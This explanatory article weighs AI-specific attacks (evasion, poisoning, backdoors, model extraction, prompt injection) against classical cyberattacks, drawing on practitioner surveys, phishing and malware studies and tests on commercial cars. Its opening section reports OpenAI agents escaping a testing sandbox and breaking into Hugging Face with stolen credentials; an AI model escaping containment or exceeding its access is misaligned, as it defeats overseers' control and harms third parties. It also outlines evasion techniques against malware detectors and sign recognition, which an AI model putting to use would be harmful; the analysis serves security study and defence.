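# How serious a threat are AI-specific attacks compared with classical cyberattacks?

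## What is an AI-specific attack, and when is it a serious threat?

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. Training on those examples produces a model, such as a spam filter, a face matcher or a chatbot. Attackers can break into the computers that hold a model, as they can with any computer, but they can also attack the model through the data it learns from and the inputs it receives. Researchers showed in 2004 that they could get past the simple models then used in spam filters. The study of such attacks is called adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that more than 11,000 papers on the subject were published between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers and security practitioners still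 disagree about how much these attacks matter compared with ordinary hacking.

An AI-specific attack exploits how a model learns or responds to input. In one demonstration, researchers stopped a vision model from recognising road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, which required no password or software bug.

A classical cyberattack relies on software bugs, stolen credentials, misconfiguration or deceiving people, whether or not the target uses AI. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a case from late 2022 in which attackers uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public index of Python software. It had the same name as a component of PyTorch, a popular framework for building models. The standard installer gave the public index priority, so it fetched the malicious package, which collected usernames,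 system settings and files and sent them to the attackers. The targets worked on AI, but the same method works on other Python projects with a similar set-up.

In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target need not be an AI system. The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, was an AI-enabled attack that did not exploit a weakness in any AI model. OpenAI reported that its own models carried it out in July 2026 during an internal security test. SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* attributed the break-in to stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws.

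Whether an attack is AI-specific depends on its mechanism. Smith and Ingram report that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face in early 2024, and that opening one of the files could run the attacker's code. This is a classical attack because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. If the attackers had instead uploaded a model trained to misbehave on a secret cue, the attack would have been AI-specific, even though victims would have downloaded it in the same way. Some attacks are mixed. For example, an intruder who steals a password and then edits a model's parameters uses a classical method of entry to get an AI-specific effect. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) already distinguished classical IT vulnerabilities from "qualitatively new attacks which are specific to AI systems".

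### Four families of attack

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misjudges it. The attacker touches only the email, image or program file that the model will examine. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give the usual formal statement. Take an input *x* with the correct answer *y*, and a model *f*. The attacker looks for an altered input *A(x)* such that

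‖*A(x)* − *x*‖ ≤ ε and *f(A(x))* ≠ *y*,

where ε caps the size of the change. In words, the new input stays close to the old one and the model gets it wrong. Such an input is an adversarial example. An attacker who holds the model can find one by computing a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would shift the output, and then moving the input in the most damaging direction. In an experiment from 2013, a photograph of a school bus, altered in ways people could not see, came out as "ostrich". Evasion also covers crude changes with no mathematics behind them, such as a blurred logo on a phishing page. The attacker gains passage: the spam arrives, or the malware runs.

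Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants data in the training set so that the resulting model misbehaves. Enough wrongly labelled examples can make a model worse for everybody. A backdoor is narrower, because the model works normally until an input contains a particular trigger. In one experiment, a poisoned model read a stop sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit sign. A backdoor lets the attacker choose which errors the model makes and when. But the attacker needs some access to the training process, so Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world.

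In model extraction, the attacker copies a model's parameters or abilities by querying it. Nothing visibly goes wrong, because the model answers correctly while the attacker collects the answers, often to train an imitation. Exact recovery is impossible in general, according to results that Vassilev and colleagues cite, but an imitation may perform about as well at the task. The attacker saves the cost of data and development. A copy also makes other attacks easier, since the attacker can develop them on the copy at leisure and then try them on the original. Related techniques can reveal information about the training data, such as whether it included a certain patient's record.

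Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the text is in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the model's own user. Prompt injection is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. The attacker's gain depends on what the model can access. An assistant with access to a mailbox might forward private messages to a stranger, while a chatbot with no tools and no private data can do little more than give a bad answer.

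### What the attacker knows and can do

Whether any of these attacks is practical depends on the attacker, so security researchers begin with a threat model, a description of the assumed attacker. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual threat model in machine learning as covering the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. A fuller model also covers resources such as time, money and skill.

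Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its parameters. A grey-box attacker knows part, perhaps the model's design but not its parameters. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Researchers run white-box tests even where no real attacker would have such knowledge, because these tests show how a defence holds up in the worst case.

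Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they rely only on interfaces open to normal users, and report that recent techniques can evade a model with fewer than 1,000 queries. This holds for a paid online service that answers every query, but less well for a spam filter. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system invisible when an outsider may not learn whether anything happened, when, or why. A spammer who gets no replies does not know whether the filter caught the messages, the recipients deleted them, or the server refused the connection. The attacker can instead train a substitute model and find adversarial examples for it. These often work on the target too, but the attacker still has to guess about everything in the target system that the substitute leaves out.

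Knowing how a system works is also different from controlling it. Someone may know every parameter of a mail filter without being able to change any of them. Even a person who knows nothing about the filter can write any email they like, and if the filter retrains on incoming mail, they can also slightly influence its training data.

### The model and the system around it

A deployed model is one component of a larger system. Other software prepares its input, and software or a person decides what to do with its output. Some inputs to the system never reach the model. For example, a network intrusion detector may handle traffic that matches a known attack signature separately, without machine learning.

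Other defences can protect a model from attack, as in the Facebook spam defence that Apruzzese and colleagues describe. A post has to get through four layers. The first checks whether a script or bot is acting, which also stops an attacker from sending hundreds of test posts in a short time. The second checks whether the account is fake or stolen. The third looks at behaviour, including how fast the account acts and how it interacts with other users. Only the fourth uses classifiers to examine the post's content, and these are the models that research papers typically attack. A spammer might therefore craft an image that the content classifier passes every time and still publish nothing, because an earlier layer blocks the account as bot-created. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Facebook is a very large company, though, and a small firm may have little more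 than a filter.

A spammer can also reach the goal without fooling the model. One who has hacked a mail administrator's account can add a sender to the list of trusted addresses, so that the messages bypass the filter. In a subtler case that Apruzzese and colleagues discuss, researchers built images whose content changed when the system resized them. The model correctly labelled the resized image, but it was no longer the picture the researchers had submitted.

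Misclassification is seldom an attacker's final goal, though some comparisons of AI-specific and traditional attacks treat it as one. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), for example, lists "misclassify outputs" among the goals of AI-specific attackers, opposite "exfiltrate data" for traditional ones. A spammer wants a sale or a password, and after getting past the filter still needs the recipient to open the message and believe it.

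Smith and Ingram argue that attacks on the software around a model are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model itself, assuming the attacker already has access to the computers. They cite Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so the two papers should not count as independent support. An insider or successful intruder has that access and therefore little reason to use adversarial examples, but for an outsider who can only send email, evasion may be the easiest attack to try.

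### When an attack is serious

How serious a threat an AI-specific attack poses depends on whether a real attacker can get the access it needs, whether it works reliably on the whole system, whether it takes less money or effort than the alternatives, and how much harm it causes.

Attacks differ widely in the access they require. Anyone can send an email to a spam filter, but a backdoor normally requires the attacker to influence the training data and later present an input with the trigger. Raff and colleagues sort combinations of attack type and access level into four groups. They call a combination realistic if an attacker could carry it out and reasonably expect to succeed, and unrealistic if it would hardly occur without negligence. The other two groups are attacks that existing techniques can stop without a hardened model, and attacks that are feasible in principle but impractical because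 of the information they require.

The attack success rate measures reliability as the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal under given test conditions. A rate measured on the model alone can mislead badly, because the system may have other defenses. Suppose an evasion method gets past a content classifier in 90% of attempts, and the other layers of defense independently stop 75%. The attacker then succeeds in 0.9 × 0.25, or 22.5%, of attempts. Even an attack with a low success rate can be a threat if the attacker needs only one success and can retry freely. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 independent attempts. The threat therefore depends heavily on whether the system limits repeated attempts.

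Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries to the model, but this count can be misleading. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade seven detectors. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608, but the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant was one person who finished on day 12. These dates overstate the winners' labour, because they had held back to watch their rivals. A criminal would also compare either attack with buying stolen passwords, which was not an option in the contest.

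Harm needs its own estimate because attackers can use the same technique for different ends, with very different consequences. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to eleven types of attack, separates attacks from their impacts for this reason.

The four answers come together in the ordinary definition of risk as likelihood times loss, which Raff and colleagues use in the form "probability of an attack" times the cost of its consequence. It helps to split the likelihood in two:

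risk = (chance of an attempt) × (chance that the attempt succeeds) × (loss if it does).

Access and cost mostly govern how often attackers try, and reliability governs how often they succeed.

Raff and colleagues apply the idea to a company considering a robust model, which is harder to evade but usually makes more ordinary mistakes. Let *A* be the accuracy of the normal model, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If all errors cost the same, every attack on the normal model succeeds, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even at *z* = *A* × *p*. If the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company should give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. This small allowance supports their view that most firms should not adopt robust models.

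However, the result depends on how much each error costs. If an error caused by an attacker costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the same equation allows a sacrifice of about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs may differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudster moves a loan to a country that will not help recover it. Two people who agree on how often an attack succeeds can therefore reasonably disagree about whether it is serious, because they expect different losses.

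### Possible, used, and as important

People arguing about these attacks often confuse three claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that an attack is possible, and a single sound demonstration is enough to establish it. For example, researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training an imitation of its model and using what they learned against the real system. Vassilev and colleagues list this among demonstrations that did not lead to attacks in the wild, meaning attacks by real actors on systems they were not invited to test.

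An attack counts as used only if a real attacker has tried it. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails in attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learned continuously from new mail. These attempts count as use whether or not they succeeded, but the number of emails doesn't measure the damage. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) recommends recording potential weaknesses as well as actual incidents, which makes sense for defenders who want warning. However, an estimate of how often attacks occur should count only the incidents.

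Judging whether AI-specific attacks matter as much as classical ones requires estimates of likelihood and loss for both, preferably for the same organisations over the same period. An attack in daily use may do very little harm, as with most spam that slips through a filter. If a single success against a critical system would cause a very large loss, an attack may deserve attention even with no recorded use.

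## Why did many practitioners rank these attacks low?

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups asked companies how they protected their machine-learning models and found that few had any defence against AI-specific attacks. Many of the people they spoke to had never heard of such attacks, so their inaction is poor evidence that the danger is low. Security practitioners who knew the research made a stronger sceptical case. They still put other threats first because the attackers they dealt with had easier methods. Most of their experience was with classifiers that detect spam, phishing and malware, and they formed this view before agents (language models connected to tools such as email) were widely used.

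### What practitioners told researchers

For a 2020 paper, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Most participants did not know how to respond, and they worried mainly about poisoning, according to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign staff to building robust models. In 2021 many developers told Boenisch and colleagues that they had never thought about securing their models. In 2022 Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the prevailing answer was "Why do so?", which became the paper's title.

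Practitioners may have ranked these attacks low because they had weighed the threat and dismissed it, or because they had never considered it. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for the reasons through long interviews with 21 data scientists and data engineers. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. None reported monitoring a deployed model for attacks. Often nobody at the company was responsible for the model's security, and the security team worked separately from the people who built it. Deadlines left no time for defences, and one participant said that a bank would not accept a less accurate model because errors cost it money.

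Some participants who dismissed the threat had misunderstood it. One worked for a company that let outsiders query its models, and believed that an attacker would need to get deep into the company's systems to use adversarial examples, but an attacker can develop them through queries alone. By contrast, a participant who worked on military intelligence said that people in that field saw such attacks all the time, and estimated that an adequate defence would take three or four specialists and millions of dollars a year.

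In interviews with 21 participants, Mink and colleagues found signs that a low ranking often meant that nobody had made a decision. They recruited through a freelancing website and do not claim that the participants represent the industry.

A more recent study, published in February 2026, does little to show whether attitudes have changed. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 professionals, five of whom said they had met security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. Those with education or work experience in security tended to be more concerned about attacks, but the survey found no such link for machine learning. However, the sample was small and the results for work experience in the two fields were close. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce a link this strong,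 was 0.035 for security and 0.056 for machine learning. Kakkad and colleagues recruited some of the professionals at a conference in 2023, so their answers may be much older than the paper.

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote in 2022 that practitioners' views had barely changed since 2020. Later surveys cannot be used to check this, because the researchers asked different kinds of people different questions. When Kakkad and colleagues asked the eight professionals who had used neural networks which attack they expected, five chose poisoning, which was also the main worry in 2020. Raff and colleagues regard poisoning as the least realistic of the main attack types, so the practitioners' worries did not match the sceptics' reasoning.

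### What phishers did to a commercial detector

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real attacks. They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. These counts are weak evidence that attacks were rare, because a keyword search misses incidents described in other words, and victims may never notice a successful evasion. Mink and colleagues argue that published reports probably undercount attacks for this reason, and none of the practitioners they interviewed was looking for attacks.

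The researchers then looked at a security company that sold a phishing detector. The detector combined several image classifiers, each with its own task, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. Their combined output scored how likely each web page was to be phishing. When the score was inconclusive, the company's analysts examined the page by hand, and the company used their verdicts to improve the detector.

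In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues considered only those connected with the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. The detector had marked 9,174 of these pages as uncertain. Two authors independently checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and met to settle disagreements. They stopped after about 4,600 pages, when they had 100 candidates. The detector had marked the other pages they reviewed as uncertain for different reasons. Some showed a new logo missing from its training data, for example, and others had a background that kept changing, as Netflix's does.

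The phishers' methods in the 100 candidate pages were simple:

| Method | Pages |
|---|---:|
| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Adding extra forms or images | 10 |
| Adding patterns to the background | 8 |
| Disguising the words for logging in | 6 |
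| Masking | 3 |

Some pages combined several methods. One disguised a login field by misspelling it as "Passwrd". Phishers had used similar tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in images, and none of these tricks required computing a gradient.

However, Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how anyone made these pages. A blurred logo looks the same whether the phisher guessed or used an algorithm to find the most damaging blur. They say the only way to be certain would be to ask the attacker. They infer that phishers guessed, since someone who can succeed by cropping a picture has little reason to try anything harder.

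The study also covered only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any phishing page altered so well that the detector confidently classified it as harmless. A skilled attacker would aim for that result. For the same reason, the 100 candidates among the 4,600 pages do not show how often phishing pages in general evade detection.

### Why attackers preferred cheap methods

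Contests are useful evidence because the attackers' methods are known. In a 2020 malware contest, some entrants built detectors, and others then altered 50 malicious Windows programs to get past them while keeping the programs working. The winning detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted and included a layer designed to catch attackers who learned by sending repeated queries. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. They said that known, simple techniques were enough.

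In the 2021 phishing contest, the number of queries separated the top teams. The winners used only 320, relying on detailed knowledge of how web pages work. The fourth-placed team also got every page past every detector but made 9,982 queries, probably with an automated method that took little human effort. The winners had considered training copies of the detectors, but that would have taken too many queries to win. A criminal who could query freely might prefer the automated method.

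Spammers on Facebook need cheap methods too. A single spam post earns very little, because few people buy counterfeit sunglasses from a stranger, so a spammer has to post a great deal. This makes the account behave unlike an ordinary user's, which Facebook's layered defence can detect. The layers also share information, so Facebook may lower the posting limit of an account that looks suspicious but not bad enough to block. Facebook's response to a bad post also varies, from a ban to a test for bots to no action, which makes it hard for the spammer to learn from failures. A patient spammer who imitated a normal user might get through, but Facebook accepts that risk because little spam earns enough to justify that much effort.

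Staff at the security company Sophos made the economic argument publicly in July 2022. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of its AI team, explained on Twitter why adversarial examples were not the team's first priority. Konstantin Berlin, who led the team, added that many more common attacks already got past detectors, and asked why this one should come first. He also argued that finding an adversarial example was the easy part. Criminals who wanted to use them on a large scale would have to build a tool that produced many different working programs that shared no feature defenders could recognise. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within a few hours and force the attackers to rewrite their tool.

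Battista Biggio, a researcher in adversarial machine learning, replied that automated searches could still find blind spots in complex systems. He added that he had never meant his work to defeat a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think both sides had a point, because they had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about large-scale attacks, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. An attacker with one valuable target might need only the few hours before Sophos reacted.

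Berlin's bet is an expert's judgement, and nobody tested it. A security vendor also doesn't bear the same losses as its customers. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of ransomware that gets past a detector, after which the customer pays the ransom. The detector's maker usually loses very little, because its contract protects it. A vendor can therefore be right about which attacks take up most of its time and still give too little weight to a rare attack that would ruin a customer.

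Raff and colleagues also compare individual attacks with easier alternatives. Researchers had warned that someone could alter a medical scan so that a model misread a cancer. To do this undetected, the attacker would need access to the hospital's data, and could then change the patient's record with much less effort. Malware authors can likewise evade modern antivirus products without machine learning by using cheap "packing" tools, which disguise a program's contents. Adversarial examples are also less reliable when the attacker doesn't fully know the target system. In one set of tests that Raff and colleagues cite, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

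Practitioners also had reason to think the research studied systems unlike their own. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their tests on images, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real machine-learning system, and 27% did not mention costs.

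In 2020 the research firm Gartner made a much more alarming prediction, that by 2022 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues cite this as a warning that had not changed practitioners' minds. As worded, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. Some of these attacks surely went unrecorded, but security companies could hardly have missed nearly a third of all cyberattacks. However, Apruzzese and colleagues' reference for the quotation leads to a Forbes article. If Gartner meant 30% of attacks involving AI, its claim was far smaller and harder to judge.

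### Six reasons to discount a real-world case

Raff and colleagues examined attacks that others had presented as happening in the real world. Most came from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the research organisation MITRE, and the rest from prominent papers. They left out cases with no details from another source, and cases in which people had fooled a model by hand. That excluded Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post racist messages. Eight cases remained, and the authors had six reasons for discounting them:

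| Reason | Cases to which Raff and colleagues applied it |
|---|---|
| The attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal | A printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition |
| The attack would not give a real attacker what they want | The hat; copying a translation model; evading Proofpoint's spam filter; fooling a voice check with added sound |
| The defender can largely stop it with existing methods outside machine learning | The voice check; a tax fraud in China |
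| Academics worked with curated data and ignored the rest of the system | The hat; the translation model; the voice check |
| Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to | The translation model |
| Outsiders reported the weakness to the owner, who acted on it, and there may be no confirmed criminal use | Proofpoint; Cylance's antivirus product; leaked code and data from a face-recognition company |

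None of the reasons applied to the eighth case, in which Google accused Microsoft in 2011 of copying its search results. Microsoft denied copying them in the way Google described, and Raff and colleagues note that neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

The most common objection was that the attack would not serve a real attacker's purpose. For instance, the researchers who copied a translation model did so for only one pair of languages. Commercial services offer more than 100 languages, and Raff and colleagues calculate that a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times to cover every pair. They conclude that building a new system would make more sense. This is a good argument against stealing the whole service, but a thief who needed only one pair would have to carry out the attack only once.

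The Cylance case is more convincing. The company's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist that prevented false alarms. Researchers reverse-engineered the product, found text that the whitelist favoured, and added it to malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. People fighting spam already knew the idea from "good word" attacks, in which spammers add harmless words to get a message past a filter.

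Only one of Raff and colleagues' reasons applies here, that outsiders had reported the weakness. This makes the case weaker evidence about criminal use, but it does not make the attack harder. Anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies.

Criminals certainly carried out the tax fraud in China. A government office there used face recognition to approve invoices for payment. The fraudsters stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes (realistic AI-generated images or videos) to make the faces respond as a live person would, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues object only that the office could have used better protection, such as fingerprints or a cryptographic key issued in person. That is sound advice for future systems, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the attack worked or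 the loss was serious. Many classical attacks also succeed because the victim neglected a known precaution. The criminals also used AI as a tool, so the case is mixed, but their plan depended on the system accepting a false face.

These two cases show that some of the six reasons concern whether anyone would attempt an attack, while others concern whether the victim could have prevented it. Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments, for banks and other targets that offer attackers large rewards, and for companies whose models go into other firms' products.

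### Crude evasion is still evasion

Critics can accept the phishing evidence and still dispute the sceptics' conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues say that phishers tried to evade the image classifiers and had some success. A page with a blurred logo exploits the way a model responds to its input, whether or not the phisher understands the mathematics. The study is therefore evidence that attackers avoided advanced mathematics, but it also shows that they attacked models. Raff and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which people fooled a model by hand, so they did not count attacks of this kind.

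Survey respondents may not have recognised attacks they already faced under the name "adversarial". Apruzzese and colleagues report that practitioners who hear of "adversarial attacks" sometimes ask whether there is any other kind. A security team might tell a researcher that adversarial examples are a low priority while spending much of its week on pages that fool its classifier. The anti-phishing company was already defending against evasion by paying analysts to examine uncertain pages and using their answers to improve its model, even if nobody there would have called this adversarial machine learning.

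This objection has limits, because some of the crude tricks would work just as well without a model to fool. "Passwrd" also gets past a simple filter that searches for the word "password", and packing can defeat scanners that look for known pieces of malicious code. Counting every such trick as an AI-specific attack would exaggerate the problem. The sceptics were also right about which defences to buy. Hardening a model against tiny, carefully calculated changes does not guarantee that it will catch a phishing page with a cropped logo, so a company facing these phishers would do better to collect examples of their pages and retrain the model. The sceptics' evidence supports giving gradient-based attacks on classifiers a low priority, but not ignoring attacks on models in general.

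That ranking depends on how hard the alternatives are, which can change. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security and the accuracy of their models, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest way in, so they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. The attacks themselves could also become easier. In Berlin's argument, the hard step was building a tool to produce varied, working malware. Someone who wants to mislead an AI agent that reads email can start by writing a sentence in plain English, but the case studies of 2022 and 2023 did not test how well that works.

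## Do attacks on classifiers, training data and model secrets work against deployed products?

Researchers have got malware past commercial antivirus products, hidden stop signs from the sign reader in a production car, and copied part of a commercial OpenAI language model. However, an attack that works on one product often fails on another. The evidence on data poisoning is less direct, because it comes mainly from public datasets and from models that researchers trained themselves.

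### How much access outsiders get

Research papers often assume access that attackers may not have. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared those assumptions with the practice of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. It covered six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing and two ways of learning about the training data. Each attack was possible against some participants' systems, but the research papers usually assumed that attackers had more access than they would in practice.

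The largest group of participants, 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs but not see the outputs. Only 4.1% gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, while 34.6% gave enough access for black-box evasion.

The number of permitted queries also differed from what researchers had assumed:

| Queries | Papers on black-box evasion needing this many | Papers on model stealing needing this many | Participants allowing this many |
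|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 0 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 15.6% |

The other 19.1% of participants did not answer. Most evasion papers use query counts in the range that companies seldom chose as a limit, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher or absent. Together, these cases account for about 24% of participants.

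Of the participants, 71.6% said that outsiders had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was public. But about 10% of those who kept their data closed had taken more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker might have altered it first. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At most 10.7% of participants drew that share of their data from public sources, and an attacker would rarely control all the public material a company collects.

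These are practitioners' own accounts of their systems, and nobody tested them. Grosse and colleagues recruited participants largely through social media and professional networks, and the survey did not cover what an insider or intruder could access. Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access. This suggests that companies often set limits on access for other reasons, such as cost or the nature of the product, and might relax them without considering attacks.

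### Malware detectors

In 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security company Skylight Cyber bypassed Cylance's antivirus product. The hard part was reverse-engineering the product to find the text that its whitelist favoured. They then only had to append the same text to each malicious file. They reported that this worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger set of 384.

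The whitelist made this attack easier, so extra components can introduce weaknesses as well as protect a model.

Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, attacked commercial products without reverse-engineering them. They took a sample of Petya, a well-known ransomware program, and added new sections filled with pieces of harmless programs. A search algorithm chose the pieces that most lowered the file's malware score on a detector running on the researchers' own computer. Against that local detector, the method needed between 10 and 500 queries, compared with tens of thousands for typical black-box attacks, and added about 700 kilobytes to a file.

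The researchers then uploaded the altered ransomware to VirusTotal, which scans files with many commercial antivirus products. The number of products that detected the ransomware fell from 59 to 40, a drop of about a third, even though the researchers had designed the attack against a different model.

The demonstration used only one file, and some of the 19 products may have relied on a fixed signature that almost any change would break, in which case the attack did not fool a model. VirusTotal's result also doesn't show what would happen on a protected computer, where other defences may watch what a program does when it runs. Many products would still detect the file if a criminal sent it to strangers, but a criminal who knew which product a company used could buy that product and test the file first.

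### Road signs and commercial cars

Attacks on sign recognition became well known because a few stickers could make a vision model miss a stop sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's camera system in real driving conditions. A later test on several cars gave much weaker results.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) recreated three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector and tried them on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. Since the carmakers keep their software secret, the researchers designed the attack stickers against two publicly available vision models, hoping the stickers would also work on the cars. They drove each car towards stop signs or 25 mph signs, depending on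 which it could recognise. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, three times each.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which were stop-sign attacks on the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another. The published rates also did not reliably predict which attacks would work. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, while one with a rate of 18.9% hid the stop sign from one car in all three runs.

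Wang and colleagues found that some cars' software stores a detected sign and its location until the car passes it, which could make hiding a sign harder than researchers had assumed. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as though the sign were there.

To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers must work every time the camera might detect it. If the camera has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the stickers work 90% of the time, the chance that they work all ten times is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attacker who wants the car to detect a false sign needs to succeed only once. Even if that attack works just 10% of the time, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

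Researchers usually average their results over many video frames, which conceals this difference. When Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of some earlier hiding attacks, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. The same feature should help an attacker who displays false signs, but Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars.

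The car that the stickers fooled had this memory for signs, and the car without it resisted every attack, so memory does not fully explain why the stickers failed. They may have been a poor match for the carmakers' models.

The researchers also tested only at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign, though a driver might still see the sign and stop. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands. For four of those brands they tested only one model, and the brand's other models may use different software.

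### What the figure of 33% measures

Raff and colleagues took their figure of at most 33%, for attackers with imperfect knowledge, from *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), which Raff co-wrote. That study tested models the researchers had trained on standard image collections, not deployed products.

Earlier research had usually let the attacker train a substitute model on exactly the same data as the target. Richards and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since companies often publish the type of model they use but seldom share their labelled data. They varied how many training images and categories the two models had in common. The attacker could not query the target and had only one attempt, because the researchers assumed a failed attack would alert the defender. Both models had the same design, which favoured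 the attacker.

The study measured success by how far the target's accuracy fell, which differs from the share of attempts that succeed. If a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 35%, the score is 35%, but the model now misclassifies half of the images it used to recognise. One setting in the study produced a score of 35%, so 33% was not the maximum even in this study.

The results were also hard to predict. With some image collections, the attack worked better when the two models had fewer categories in common. Results also varied more between runs when the models shared few categories, which is a problem for an attacker with only one chance. Richards and colleagues then developed a version that ignored randomly chosen categories while searching for a change to the image. This made success more predictable and gave the attacker a usable estimate of the minimum success to expect. The method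 took far more computing, but an attacker would not have to repeat the study's hundreds of runs.

Hardening the target did not always help either. When the attacker's categories differed greatly from the target's, a hardened model was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than an ordinary one. The study gives good reason to doubt success rates from papers in which attacker and target share their data. It doesn't establish a general success rate for attacks on products, where rates range from near 90% for Cylance to zero for three of the four cars.

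### Network intrusion detectors

A network intrusion detector looks for signs of an attack in a company's network traffic. Evading one is harder than evading an image classifier, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, draft, March 2026). The paper reviews attacks published since 2022 and examines what each would require outside a laboratory.

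An outsider usually can't see the detector's verdicts, since alerts go to the company's own staff. The attacker also doesn't know which properties of the traffic the model uses. These might include the length of a connection, the size of the largest packet or the number of packets the target sends back. Many papers avoid this problem by directly changing the numbers the model receives, but a real attacker can only change the traffic and hope the numbers change as intended.

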